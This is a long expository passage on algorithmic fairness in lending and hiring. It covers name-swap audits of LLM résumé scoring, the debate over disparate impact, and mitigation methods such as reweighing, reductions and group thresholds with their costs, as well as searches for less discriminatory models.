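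The audit shows that a model can misprice loans for a group without using group membership. However, it covers only one platform, and it can't detect unfair refusals because it includes only loans that were made. It also relies on inferred race, and Coots and colleagues cite evidence that this can make disparities look smaller than they are. BISG probabilities partly reflect where people live, so some of what the second model learned may concern neighbourhoods rather than race. The cause of the miscalibration is also uncertain. Coots and colleagues suggest that borrowers with the same income may differ in whether family or friends can help them through a bad month, but they did not test this.

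### Changing only a name

Economists have long sent employers pairs of fictional applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Researchers now run the same test on language models, which can process hundreds of thousands of résumés.

In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 fictional résumés for entry-level jobs on a scale from 0 to 100. They randomly assigned each résumé a work history, education, skills and a name that suggested a race and a gender. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), a summary by the researchers, gives the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Compared with white men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, white women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. These differences are tiny, but they matter when an employer uses a cut-off.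 If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, about 35 percent of candidates would pass. Compared with white men's chances of passing, Black women's would be 1.7 percentage points higher, white women's 1.4 points higher and Black men's 1.4 points lower. All five models favoured women, and most penalised Black men.

Other experiments have found different patterns. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested each of 14 models on 24,024 pairs of candidates for real job postings, asking for a yes or no to a phone interview. The candidates in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, selected only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, a difference equal to 2.1 percent of all pairs. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured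 white names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points, although two of those results are not significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

The two studies contradict each other about GPT-3.5 Turbo, which gave women higher scores in the first experiment but favoured men by 1.9 points in the second. The experiments used different résumés, prompts and tasks (a score out of 100 in one, a yes or no in the other). An employer therefore has to test a model with its own prompt and its own kind of decision, rather than rely on published results. Gao and colleagues suggest that the newer models reflect developers' efforts to train bias out. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) offer the same hypothesis in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, which found that models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates, but neither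 group tested it.

Even a perfect name test shows only whether a model reacts to a name when everything else is equal, which is closer to disparate treatment than to disparate impact. In a real applicant pool, men and women also differ in other ways. Suppose a model rejects everyone with a gap in their employment history and accepts everyone else, and 40 percent of the men and 60 percent of the women who apply have a gap. Changing the name on a résumé would never change the decision, but the model would select 60 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women, an impact ratio of 0.67. Conversely, a model that penalized gaps but gave a bonus to female names might select men and women at equal rates and still fail a name test.

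A résumé can also reveal who wrote it in ways other than the name. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) compared male and female versions of 2,484 résumés, keeping the jobs, education and skills the same. The versions differed in name, title and pronouns, and in descriptions such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Five models each estimated suitable salaries, once as a regular recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average was 1.0 to 2.8 percent higher for the male versions. The researchers then varied the name, title and pronouns separately from the descriptions. Where these markers had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap, and the descriptions for the rest. A test that changed only the markers would miss the effect of the descriptions. The size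 of that effect among real applicants is unknown, because the researchers deliberately chose stereotyped descriptions.

Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, try to bring the test closer to a real pool. They built 60,800 résumés from American population statistics, so that education and experience differ between groups roughly as they do among workers in five occupations. They then divided the effect of race or gender that runs through the résumé into two parts:

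indirect effect = effect through qualifications + effect through name and address

If a group loses 5 points through qualifications and gains 5 through names, the effects cancel out and a comparison of average scores would miss both. But like regression, this method requires someone to decide that education and experience are legitimate qualifications for the job, and Yu and colleagues say the factors could be sorted in other ways.

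Much of a disparity also remains when a model's decisions no longer depend on group markers. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, treated census records as job applications and corrected the decisions that depended on markers of sex, race or age. The impact ratio rose substantially but stayed below 0.8, because factors the study counted as merit, such as education and working hours, were linked to group membership.

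An auditor with access to the model can run both kinds of test. Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, note that an algorithm can be run on a whole population and then run again with altered inputs, which is impossible with a human manager. They conclude that disparate impact law works better for algorithms than for people, and that the main obstacle for plaintiffs is getting the data. Their argument is persuasive for the first step of a claim, proving a disparity. It is harder to determine whether the disparity is justified, because that depends on how well the model predicts what the job requires.

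### Does an explained disparity still call for a remedy?

Suppose group B has lower incomes than group A, income predicts repayment equally well in both, and the lender applies one threshold to accurate scores. The difference in approval rates then comes entirely from the groups' different circumstances.

Grossman and colleagues argue that a disparity is justified if the decisions serve a legitimate goal as well as possible. The lender did not cause the difference in incomes. To equalize approval rates, it would have to refuse people who are likely to repay or lend to people who are likely to default, and a default can hurt the borrower as well as the lender. On this view, schools, wages and taxes are better ways to address unequal incomes. Some opponents of disparate impact law go much further. Banks and Wu (2026), in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, describe an executive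 order in which President Trump condemned disparate impact and told agencies to stop using it as a basis for liability. The argument about the lender does not support that order, because it applies only to disparities with a good justification, and Duke Power had no such justification.

People who favour a remedy reply that the circumstances often result from earlier discrimination. Black workers in North Carolina in the 1960s, for example, were less likely to have diplomas after attending segregated schools. An accurate model can also prolong such a difference, since someone who cannot borrow may be unable to start a business or buy a home, and so will have fewer assets when applying for another loan. If every institution can attribute the disparity to causes elsewhere, none has to act. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, which considers disparate impact law essential for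 AI, adds that the same tools could direct resources to neighbourhoods that have long lacked them.

The two sides partly disagree about what disparate impact law is for. Kim and Eisler distinguish between using it to expose hidden intent and using it to correct structural inequality. A convincing explanation based on income would end the inquiry under the first purpose, but under the second it only identifies what needs to change. *The Arity of Disparity*, a paper on fair lending, values both equal outcomes and equal validity (roughly, predictions that work equally well for every group) and warns that improving one often worsens the other. It suggests searching for less discriminatory alternatives to help balance them. This should appeal to both sides when an alternative doesn't reduce accuracy or profit, but it leaves open how much of either a lender should give up for a smaller disparity.

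For the fintech loans, a model that priced risk correctly for every group would charge Black borrowers more and approve fewer of them. Someone who wants equal treatment at equal risk would see this as correcting an error, while someone concerned with unequal circumstances would see it as worsening an existing disadvantage.

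## How can data, models or thresholds be changed to reduce a disparity?

A lender that wants a smaller disparity can change the data it trains its model on, the way the model learns, or the thresholds that turn scores into decisions. All three approaches require records of which group past applicants belonged to. Some methods also require each new applicant's group, which the law may not allow.

### Eighty more loans

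The lender approves 600 people in group A and 400 in group B, an impact ratio of 0.67. If it approved another 80 people in group B, the ratio would be 480/600, or 0.80, which meets the four-fifths rule. Suppose half of the new borrowers repay.

| Group B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 400 | 480 |
| Approved and repay | 320 | 360 |
| Approved and default | 80 | 120 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 90% |
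| False positive rate | 13.3% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 75% |

The 40 people who repay gain, but the other 40 default, which may leave them worse off than a refusal would have. The lender bears the losses on those loans. Nobody in group A loses anything as long as the lender has the money for 80 more loans. If it could make only 1,000 loans, it would have to approve 555 people in group A and 445 in group B. Of the 45 people in group A who would lose their loans, 36 would have repaid.

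The change also makes the lender violate two criteria it used to meet. Creditworthy applicants now have a 90 percent chance of approval in group B and an 80 percent chance in group A, which violates equal opportunity. Approved applicants are less likely to be creditworthy in group B than in group A, which violates predictive parity.

Even a repayment rate of one half may be optimistic. In the scores from earlier sections, the highest-scoring remaining applicants in group B are 80 people who score 0.35, and only 28 of them would repay. At that rate, the positive predictive value would fall to 72.5 percent and the true positive rate would rise to 87 percent.

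### Changing the training data

Deleting group membership from a model's inputs is the simplest change, but it rarely removes a disparity. In a simulation from Stanford MSE 125, deleting only group membership would narrow the gap between two groups' average predictions from 10.5 percentage points to roughly 4. Stanford MSE 125 uses the simulation to argue that deletion can widen the gap, but its comparison is misleading because the 14.7-point gap it reports comes from a model that also lacks a direct measure of each person's ability to repay.

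Reweighing, which Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders published in 2012, keeps every record but gives some more weight than others. Each combination of group and repayment is a category. A record's weight is the number of people its category would contain if group and repayment were unrelated, divided by the number it actually contains. Half of the lender's 2,000 applicants would repay, so each of the four categories would contain 500 people if the two were unrelated.

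| Category | Actual number | Number if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, would repay | 600 | 500 | 0.83 |
| Group A, would default | 400 | 500 | 1.25 |
| Group B, would repay | 400 | 500 | 1.25 |
| Group B, would default | 600 | 500 | 0.83 |

During training, an error on a record with a weight of 1.25 counts as 1.25 errors. In the weighted data, half of each group repays, so a feature that reveals only a person's group no longer helps by itself to predict repayment.

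However, equalizing the rate of positive labels across groups doesn't guarantee equal predictions. Suppose 700 of 1,000 people in group A and 300 of 1,000 in group B have high incomes, and in both groups 75 percent of high earners and 25 percent of everyone else repay. Reweighing lowers the estimated repayment rate for high earners from 75 to 72 percent and raises it for the others from 25 to 28 percent. With a threshold of 0.5, a model that uses only income makes the same decisions as before, approving every high earner and nobody else, which is 70 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B. In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) found in experiments on real data that reweighing reduced accuracy only slightly but often left a substantial disparity.

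*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) presents a test of the data and a way to repair them. The test measures how well a model can guess each applicant's group from the other features. The 2015 version of the paper turned the four-fifths rule into a definition in computer science.

To see how this relates to disparate impact, suppose a lender approves 50 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B, a ratio of exactly 0.8. Someone who knew only the decisions could guess that approved applicants belong to group A and refused ones to group B. This guess is wrong for 50 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B. The average of these two figures, the balanced error rate, is 45 percent, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. A lower impact ratio would make the decisions an even better guide to the group. So if no model can guess the group from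 the features with a balanced error rate of 45 percent or less, then no rule that uses those features and approves 40 percent of group B can have a ratio of 0.8 or less. When the lender approves a share β of group B, the limit is:

1/2 − β/8

The test is very weak when a lender approves few people. If it approves 1 percent of group A and 0.5 percent of group B, the impact ratio is 0.5, but guessing applicants' groups from its decisions gives a balanced error rate of 49.75 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from random guessing. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) proves that a high balanced error rate does not by itself rule out disparate impact. Conversely, data that fail the test could produce a large disparity under some rule, but not necessarily under the lender's.

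The repair replaces each person's value with one based only on their rank within their own group. In an invented example from Feldman and colleagues, women's scores on the SAT, a college admission test, average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both receive 625, the midpoint of their two scores. After the repair, the scores have the same distribution in both groups. A partial repair moves each value only part of the way. For example, a half repair would give the woman 687.5 and the man 562.5.

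Repairing features so that each has the same distribution in every group requires knowing each new applicant's group, and it works only for features with a natural order, such as income. Because each feature is repaired separately, combinations of features can still be used to predict a person's group. For example, if people with high incomes tend to have long job tenure in group A and short tenure in group B, that difference remains after the repair. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, point out that a decision-maker who wants equal selection rates does better to repair the final risk score than the features used to compute it.

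### Changing how the model learns

Agarwal and colleagues build the fairness criterion into training. They train a model to make as few errors as possible while keeping each group's selection rate within a chosen distance of the overall rate. They call the method a reduction because it turns this constrained problem into a series of ordinary training problems in which some mistakes are weighted more heavily than others.

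1. Train a model to make as few errors as possible.
2. Compare each group's selection rate with the overall rate.
3. Add a cost for approving people in a group the model approves too often, and a discount for approving people in a group it approves too rarely.
4. Retrain with the new costs, adjust them again, and repeat until further changes make little difference.
5. For each new applicant, pick one of the trained models at random and use its decision.

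In the lending example, let each mistake cost 1, and let δ be the amount added to the cost of each approval in group A and subtracted from it in group B. Approving someone in group A with score *s* has an expected cost of (1 − *s*) + δ, and refusing them has an expected cost of *s*. Approval therefore has the lower expected cost when *s* is above (1 + δ)/2 in group A and above (1 − δ)/2 in group B. No decisions change until δ reaches 0.30, when the threshold in group B falls to 0.35 and the 80 people with that score become worth approving.

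Demographic parity requires raising δ to 0.60. The threshold in group A is then 0.80, which is also the score of the 600 people the lender approves in that group, so approving them and refusing them give the same expected loss. Some of the trained models approve all 600 and others approve none. A random mixture that uses a model approving all 600 for 80 percent of the time approves 480 on average, the same number as in group B.

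The calculation above assumes that group membership is an input to the model, so the costs act like separate thresholds for each group. But the method needs group membership only during training. If the final model can't use group membership, the costs instead change how much the model relies on features that differ between the groups.

The same procedure works for equalized odds and several other criteria, but not for calibration or predictive parity, because those two criteria compare people who received the same prediction. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) notes that the original procedure handles only yes-or-no outcomes and typically one criterion. The paper extends the procedure to outcomes with more than two categories.

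Some organisations will not want to pick a model at random for each applicant. Agarwal and colleagues offer a version that tries many values of the costs and keeps a single model. This is practical for two groups, but with four groups the search has to cover three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds.

### Changing the thresholds

A lender can also keep the model unchanged and set a different threshold for each group. If the scores are fine-grained, one threshold per group is enough to equalize either selection rates or true positive rates. Equalized odds requires both true positive rates and false positive rates to match across groups, which one threshold per group usually cannot achieve.

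Hardt and colleagues use randomization to give every group the same true and false positive rates. A lender using their method first calculates both rates for each group at every possible threshold. Choosing at random between two thresholds gives rates in between, which makes many more combinations possible. The lender then finds the combinations that are possible in every group and picks the one that costs it least. In each group, it approves everyone above an upper threshold, refuses everyone below a lower one, and approves those in between at random, with a probability set for that group.

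They also give a version for systems that output only a yes or a no. The lender's rates in group A are 80 percent for true positives and 30 percent for false positives. To match them in group B, it can approve a share *u* of the people it used to approve there and a share *v* of those it used to refuse:

0.80*u* + 0.20*v* = 0.80

0.133*u* + 0.867*v* = 0.30

The solution is *u* = 0.95 and *v* = 0.20. In group B, the lender now refuses 20 people it used to approve and approves 120 it used to refuse. Sixteen people in each set would repay, so creditworthy people in group B get as many loans as before, but the number of borrowers who default rises from 80 to 180. The change equalizes the rates only by making the lender's predictions as bad for group B as they are for group A.

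The lender can change thresholds without retraining the model, and can calculate the new thresholds from group totals alone. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes changing thresholds as a standard way to control error rates, and often only a first step before pursuing other goals.

### What a correction costs

Suppose each repaid loan earns the lender $1,000 and each default costs it $1,000. A loan to someone with a repayment chance of *s* earns $1,000 × (2*s* − 1) on average, which is positive when *s* is above 0.5. Refusing someone at 0.6 or approving someone at 0.4 lowers expected profit, whichever group they belong to. A single threshold of 0.5 therefore maximizes expected profit, as long as the scores are accurate for both groups.

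With the lender's three scores, the cheapest ways to meet each criterion are as follows. (It already meets equal opportunity.)

| Rule | Approved (A, B) | Repay | Default | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 600, 400 | 800 | 200 | $600,000 |
| Four-fifths rule | 600, 480 | 828 | 252 | $576,000 |
| Demographic parity | 480, 480 | 732 | 228 | $504,000 |
| Equalized odds | 600, 500 | 800 | 300 | $500,000 |

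Hardt and colleagues did a similar calculation with their American credit scores, for a lender that breaks even when 82 percent of borrowers avoid default. Equal opportunity kept 92.8 percent of the maximum profit, equalized odds 80.2 percent and demographic parity 69.8 percent. A single credit score threshold for everyone kept 99.3 percent. It missed the maximum because the same score implied different risks in different groups, so the most profitable policy would have used a separate score threshold for each group, set at the same level of risk.

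Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that the best bail rule applies the same risk threshold to every defendant. If *p* is the chance that a defendant will commit a violent crime when released, and *c* is the harm of detaining someone, measured in crimes, then detention has a net benefit of *p* − *c*, so the best rule is to detain everyone whose risk exceeds *c*. If a court can detain only a fixed number of people, detaining a defendant with a 20 percent risk instead of one with a 10 percent risk would prevent more crime. They also prove that the best way to satisfy demographic parity or equal false positive rates is to give each group its own threshold.

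To measure the trade-off, the study used records of 3,377 Black and white defendants in Broward County and trained a model to predict rearrest for a violent crime within two years, without using race. Each rule detained 30 percent of defendants. The results are averages over 100 random splits of the data into training and test sets.

| Criterion | Increase in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees whom a single threshold would release |
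|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates at similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

The single threshold also has a drawback, since it detained 40 percent of Black defendants and 18 percent of white defendants. Among people who were not rearrested for a violent crime, it detained 32 percent of Black defendants and 14 percent of white defendants. Equalizing detention rates would free some Black defendants, but more lower-risk white defendants would be detained and more people would become victims of crime. The calculation assumes that detention does equal harm to everyone and leaves out long-term effects.

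*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* objects that such figures are only as reliable as the outcome they count. If two groups commit crimes equally often but police arrest a larger share of the offenders in one group, a court that follows accurate predictions of rearrest will detain more people from that group. Detaining equal shares would prevent more crime, but it would look like a loss of accuracy in the rearrest data. The article argues that in the COMPAS data, fairness constraints do not reduce the kind of accuracy that matters.

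This is a good reason not to read the 9 percent as an established increase in crime, but it does not show that the true increase is zero. Corbett-Davies and colleagues counted only violent rearrests, and for violent crimes Fogliato and colleagues found a higher arrest rate among white offenders. If the Broward labels reflect the same difference, the true increase could be as large as the measured one or larger. The article itself says that reliable data exist only on who gets arrested, so it is as hard to show that a fairness constraint adds no crime as to show how much it adds.

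### Which methods work best?

Agarwal and colleagues compared their method with reweighing, group thresholds and relabelling, which switches the labels of borderline cases before training. They used four datasets of 7,918 to 60,420 people, covering income, rearrest, bar exams and occupations, and kept a quarter of each for testing. Nearly every method reduced the disparity substantially with little loss of accuracy. The largest relative loss of accuracy was in predicting who in the Dutch census had a prestigious job. Their method matched or beat the others. Group thresholds removed the disparity almost completely but sometimes produced more errors than their method at a similar disparity.

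Many later papers also claimed to beat group thresholds. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that two mistakes distorted these comparisons. Some comparisons gave the new method a better underlying model. Others let the new method leave a small gap between groups but required group thresholds to leave none.

Researchers can use a technique called unprocessing to compare fairness methods on equal terms. They take a model trained with a fairness constraint and choose the group thresholds that make it as accurate as possible, ignoring fairness. This recovers the underlying unconstrained model. They can then set new group thresholds on that model that allow the same gap between groups as any rival method.

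Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models on six datasets with up to 2.3 million records. For each of the five main datasets, drawn from US Census Bureau surveys, they trained 50 versions of each of 20 methods, including the reductions method and two that alter the data. They then took the most accurate model and varied its threshold for each group. At every level of disparity, this matched or beat all 1,000 models, within statistical error. The methods that altered the data did worst. The reductions method did well but took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model.

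Hardt co-invented the group threshold method, but the size of the study and its published code make the result hard to dismiss. A 2016 proof by Hardt and colleagues also helps explain it. They showed that if a score is close to the best possible, thresholds derived from it are too. Special training was still useful, because in three of the five main datasets the most accurate model had itself been produced with a fairness method, which had apparently found better scores.

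The study covers only equalized odds, and only data in tables, not text or images. More importantly, group thresholds require the decision-maker to know and use each applicant's group. An employer that cannot do so may still prefer the reductions method, which needs the group only in training.

### What the toolkits offer

Two free software packages, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), let anyone who can train a model in Python use most of these methods. Fairlearn grew out of Microsoft's code for the reductions method, and AIF360 came from IBM.

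| Stage | Fairlearn | AIF360 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Correlation remover, which subtracts the part of each feature that group membership predicts | Reweighing, the repair by Feldman and colleagues, and learned representations that hide the group |
| During training | Reductions, in random and single-model versions | The same reductions, and training against a second model that tries to guess the group |
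| After training | Group thresholds | Randomized equalized odds, and a version that preserves calibration |

*BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on methods for reducing disparities, explains that in AIF360's single-model version of reductions, the limit a user enters applies to each group's distance from the overall rate, so the gap between two groups can be up to twice that limit. A limit of 5 percentage points, for example, allows one group to be 5 points above the overall rate and the other 5 points below. When Cruz and Hardt wrote their paper, popular packages had no efficient way to apply group thresholds that allow a small gap, so they released their own package, error-parity.

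### Equality that leaves people worse off

A rule that only limits the gap between groups can be satisfied by harming the better-off group. Philosophers call this levelling down. In the lending example, the most profitable way to reach demographic parity is to cut approvals in group A from 600 to 480. Of the 120 people no longer approved, 96 would have repaid, and none of those loans goes to group B.

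The lender could instead keep all 600 loans in group A and raise group B to 600. That would reduce profit to $480,000, only $24,000 less than under levelling down. But 160 of the 200 new borrowers in group B would default, so the group might not benefit. No way of equalising selection rates is attractive when the scores are this weak.

Two corrections from earlier sections had similar effects. The method of Pleiss and colleagues made scores less informative for the better-predicted group, and the business loan correction raised predicted defaults for every type of business. In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, Baumann (2025) also identifies cases where fairness constraints leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

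An organisation can detect levelling down by comparing each group's rates before and after the correction, because the gap between groups is not enough to identify it. It can also require that no group's true positive rate falls, although this does not protect people who default on loans they should not have received.

Hardt and colleagues see a benefit in making the decision-maker bear the consequences of poor predictions. Under a single threshold, a lender has little reason to learn how to assess a small group that it predicts badly. Under equal opportunity, it must approve more people from that group, including more who default, until it learns to distinguish those who will repay from those who won't. This incentive is weaker if the lender can meet the criterion by refusing good applicants from the other group. Hardt and colleagues recommend first finding better features and more data,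 and changing thresholds only when those are no longer options.

### Corrections that do not hold on new data

Even after a correction removes a disparity among past applicants, chance alone can produce one among new applicants. If a lender's true approval rates are 60 and 48 percent, its impact ratio is exactly 0.80, but about half of all new batches of applicants will produce a lower ratio. With 1,000 applicants per group, the lender would have to aim for a ratio of about 0.86 to stay above 0.80 in 95 percent of batches.

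Corrections carry over less well to new data when groups are small. In Agarwal and colleagues' guarantee for their method, the possible disparity on new data typically shrinks with the square root of the number of training records from each group, so halving it takes four times as many records. Equalized odds requires enough people who repaid and enough who defaulted in each group, so the relevant numbers are even smaller. *FIFA* (2022) modifies training so that corrections carry over better when some of these categories are small, and it can be combined with both versions of reductions.

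Wrong group labels also weaken a correction. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) examines this problem for the randomized method. If the lender mislabels 200 of the 1,000 people in each group, 200 people in group A get group B's lower threshold and 200 people in group B do not.

New applicants may also differ systematically from the people in the training data. This may be why Bommasani and colleagues still found adverse impact in some positions after pymetrics had tried to remove disparities from its models. An employer can only tell whether a correction still works by measuring selection rates again for each position once real applicants arrive.

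## How does one search for a less discriminatory model?

The lender in the previous section had to give up $24,000 in profit to raise its impact ratio from 0.67 to 0.80. That calculation kept the applicants' scores fixed. A model with different features or settings would score them differently and might approve more people in group B without making more mistakes. Such a model could serve as the less discriminatory alternative in the third step of a disparate impact claim.

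### Equally accurate models that select different people

Many models can predict about equally well but disagree about individuals, which computer scientists call model multiplicity. Suppose the best models a bank can build get one applicant in ten wrong. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) point out in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that for ten applicants there can be ten such models, each wrong about a different person. With thousands of applicants there are far more ways to distribute the errors, and some of them bring selection rates for different groups closer together.

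This table compares the lender's current model with three invented ones.

| Model | Wrongly approved (A, B) | Wrongly refused (A, B) | Approved (A, B) | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 120, 80 | 120, 80 | 600, 400 | 0.67 |
| Model 2 | 140, 60 | 100, 100 | 640, 360 | 0.56 |
| Model 3 | 100, 100 | 140, 60 | 560, 440 | 0.79 |
| Model 4 | 90, 110 | 150, 50 | 540, 460 | 0.85 |

All four models make 400 errors on 2,000 applicants, so each is 80 percent accurate. Each also leads to 1,000 loans, of which 800 are repaid, for a profit of $600,000. A lender that looked only at accuracy or profit would have no reason to prefer Model 4 to Model 2.

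Whether the lender could build Model 4 depends on what its features reveal about applicants, so the arithmetic alone does not guarantee it. Black and colleagues acknowledge that with unlimited data there would be a single best model. Real models learn from limited data and fall short of that model, often by a lot, which leaves room for alternatives. A lender whose model already uses nearly all the information in its features would have much less room.

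### The argument for a duty to search

Traditionally, the person who complains has to produce a less discriminatory alternative. Black and colleagues think the firm should have to look for one before it uses a model.

1. When a model has a disparate impact, an equally accurate model with a smaller one almost always exists.
2. Developers are unlikely to find it by accident, because they choose among models for performance alone.
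3. Civil rights law aims to remove arbitrary barriers, and a disparity that a firm could avoid at no cost is arbitrary.
4. Developers already train and compare many models, while rejected applicants have neither the data nor the money to do so.
5. The law should therefore require firms to make a reasonable search and to adopt what they find.

Under this proposal, a firm that pleads business necessity would have to show that it had searched for a less discriminatory model, and new rules on algorithms would also require a search. The proposal covers only employment, housing and credit. At the time of publication, no court had ruled on such a duty, but the article cites decisions from the early 1970s in which the existence of alternatives was relevant to the employer's defence.

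Black and colleagues infer the first premise from the large number of equally accurate models, since a developer who isn't looking for the least discriminatory one will hardly ever pick it by chance. Some alternative is therefore likely to have a smaller disparity, but the difference could be too small to matter.

Critics also worry that a search has no clear stopping point. One wrote on a financial services blog that "no constraints or limits on this search have been proposed", and others object that a firm cannot prove that no alternative exists. Black and colleagues reply that a firm would only have to show reasonable effort, judged by the cost of the search, the industry's best practices and the size of the disparity. The firm would document what it tried and why it stopped. Black and colleagues also accept that some algorithms are too flawed to use at all, and that the best alternative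 may not be an algorithm.

### How a search runs

A developer starts by dividing past records into training data, evaluation data and test data, and then proceeds in steps.

1. Train many candidate models on the training data. Vary the features, the settings, the sample of records and the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training. Models trained with a fairness constraint can be candidates too.
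2. Measure each candidate's accuracy and disparity on the evaluation data, and plot one against the other.
3. Discard the candidates that are not accurate enough, and choose the one with the smallest disparity from the rest.
4. Measure the chosen model on the test data, which has played no part in the search.

In the plot, the models that no other model beats on both accuracy and disparity form a frontier. If the current model lies well inside it, the developer can reduce the disparity without losing accuracy. If it lies on the frontier, reducing the disparity means losing some accuracy, at least among the models tried.

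The last step matters because choosing the best of many models on one sample exaggerates the gain. Suppose 100 candidates all have a true gap in selection rates of 10 percentage points, but chance moves each measured gap up or down by about 2 points. The lowest of the 100 measured gaps will be around 5 points. The developer would seem to have halved the disparity, although every candidate is equally bad, and on fresh data the gap would return to about 10 points. If the true gaps also varied, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner would look 5.6 points better than average but would really be only 1.1 points better. (Candidates measured on the same applicants share some of their luck, so the exaggeration is usually smaller than this.)

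In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) tested this kind of search on two public datasets. One, called Adult, is used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, and the other to predict creditworthiness in Germany. For each type of model, they trained 10,000 versions, drew up to 100 of them at random, chose the one with the smallest disparity on the evaluation data, and measured it on the test data. They repeated the draw 2,000 times. The table compares the chosen models with the average candidate on the Adult dataset. Utility here is the true positive rate minus a weighted false positive rate.

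| Type of model | What varied | Change in disparity | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Sample of records | −4.5 points | −1.1 points (not significant) |
| Logistic regression | Sample of records | −1.7 points | −1.9 points |
| Random forest | Random seed | −0.6 points | +1.3 points |
| Random forest | Sample of records | −1.0 points | +1.2 points |

The disparity fell in every row, and for the random forests utility also rose. But the forests started with the widest disparities, and a reduction of one point or less would not be enough for a model far below the four-fifths threshold to meet it. In the German data, where the sample was small and the disparity already slight, the search made no significant difference.

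The search also often missed the best candidate. In the Adult data, the chosen model had the smallest disparity on the test data in 30 to 73 percent of runs, depending on the type of model. In the German data it did so in less than 2 percent of runs, about as often as a model picked at random from 100. An honest search will therefore regularly reject a model that later proves less discriminatory, so Laufer and colleagues warn against penalising a firm for doing this.

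### What counts as an alternative in court

A developer can set test data aside, but by the time a case reaches court both sides may have seen all the data, leaving none for testing a proposed model. Laufer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a deliberately absurd rule that approves everyone in the lender's old records who repaid and everyone who has applied since. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old records and has no disparity among the new applicants, but it is useless for deciding about anyone else. No court would accept it, but a very flexible model can memorise its data in much the same way, and there is no sharp line between such a model and the absurd rule.

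They define a less discriminatory alternative as a model that one can reasonably expect to be at least as accurate as the original on future applicants and to have a significantly smaller disparity. They conclude that numbers alone cannot define one, though measuring both models on representative data is usually enough when they are of the same type. If someone proposes a huge neural network as an alternative to a simple formula, the court also has to ask whether the network's better results will last.

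A lender may also pick one of two models that look identical during development, then learn from new applicants a year later that the other would have had a smaller disparity. Holding the lender liable would punish it for something it could not have known. Laufer and colleagues suggest judging past conduct by the data available during development. All the data, including the new applicants, give the best forecast for deciding which model to use from now on. A court that wants to both judge past conduct and decide which model to use next faces some tension between these two standards, which Laufer and colleagues leave unresolved.

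Differing base rates don't necessarily rule out a less discriminatory alternative, though firms might also argue that they do. For the lender, a perfect model would approve 600 people in group A and 400 in group B. Equalising these numbers means changing at least 200 correct decisions, for instance by refusing 200 good applicants in group A, which leaves 1,800 of 2,000 decisions correct. The most accurate rule with equal selection rates is therefore 90 percent accurate. The lender's model is only 80 percent accurate, so base rates alone don't prevent it from equalising selection rates without losing accuracy. Laufer and colleagues prove a general version of this result and conclude that base rates rarely prevent equality at realistic levels of accuracy. Their proof doesn't show that a real model could reach equality, however, because it relies on knowing applicants' actual outcomes when deciding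 whom to approve.

Firms can also argue that the search is too hard for a computer, but the difficulty of finding the exact optimum is no excuse if the law ignores trivial improvements. Laufer and colleagues prove that deciding whether a less discriminatory alternative exists is NP-complete, which means no known method can always do it quickly, even if the firm knows everyone's true chance of repayment. With the same knowledge, however, a firm can quickly find a model very close to the least discriminatory one.

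### When to stop

Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose a rule for ending a search. The developer decides in advance how large an expected reduction in the disparity would justify the cost of training one more model. The expected reduction is:

chance that the next model beats the best so far × average improvement if it does

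If the same random procedure produces every model, the sixty-first has on average a 1 in 61 chance of beating the first 60. The developer may have been unlucky so far, however, so Hays and colleagues use a more cautious figure. After *t* models, the chance is at most

1 − [(*t* − 1)/α + 1]^(−1/(*t* − 1))

where α is the accepted risk that this limit is wrong at any point in the search. The developer can therefore check after every model without weakening the guarantee. With α at 5 percent, the limit is 11 percent after 60 models.

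Suppose the best model so far has a gap of 5 points, and training another is worthwhile only if it is expected to reduce the gap by at least 0.1 points. No improvement can exceed 5 points, so the developer can stop once the chance of finding a better model falls to 2 percent, which takes about 450 models. If better models are at least as rare as worse ones, the average improvement is at most half the remaining gap, and about 205 models are enough. The developer can then show the calculation to a court or an internal reviewer.

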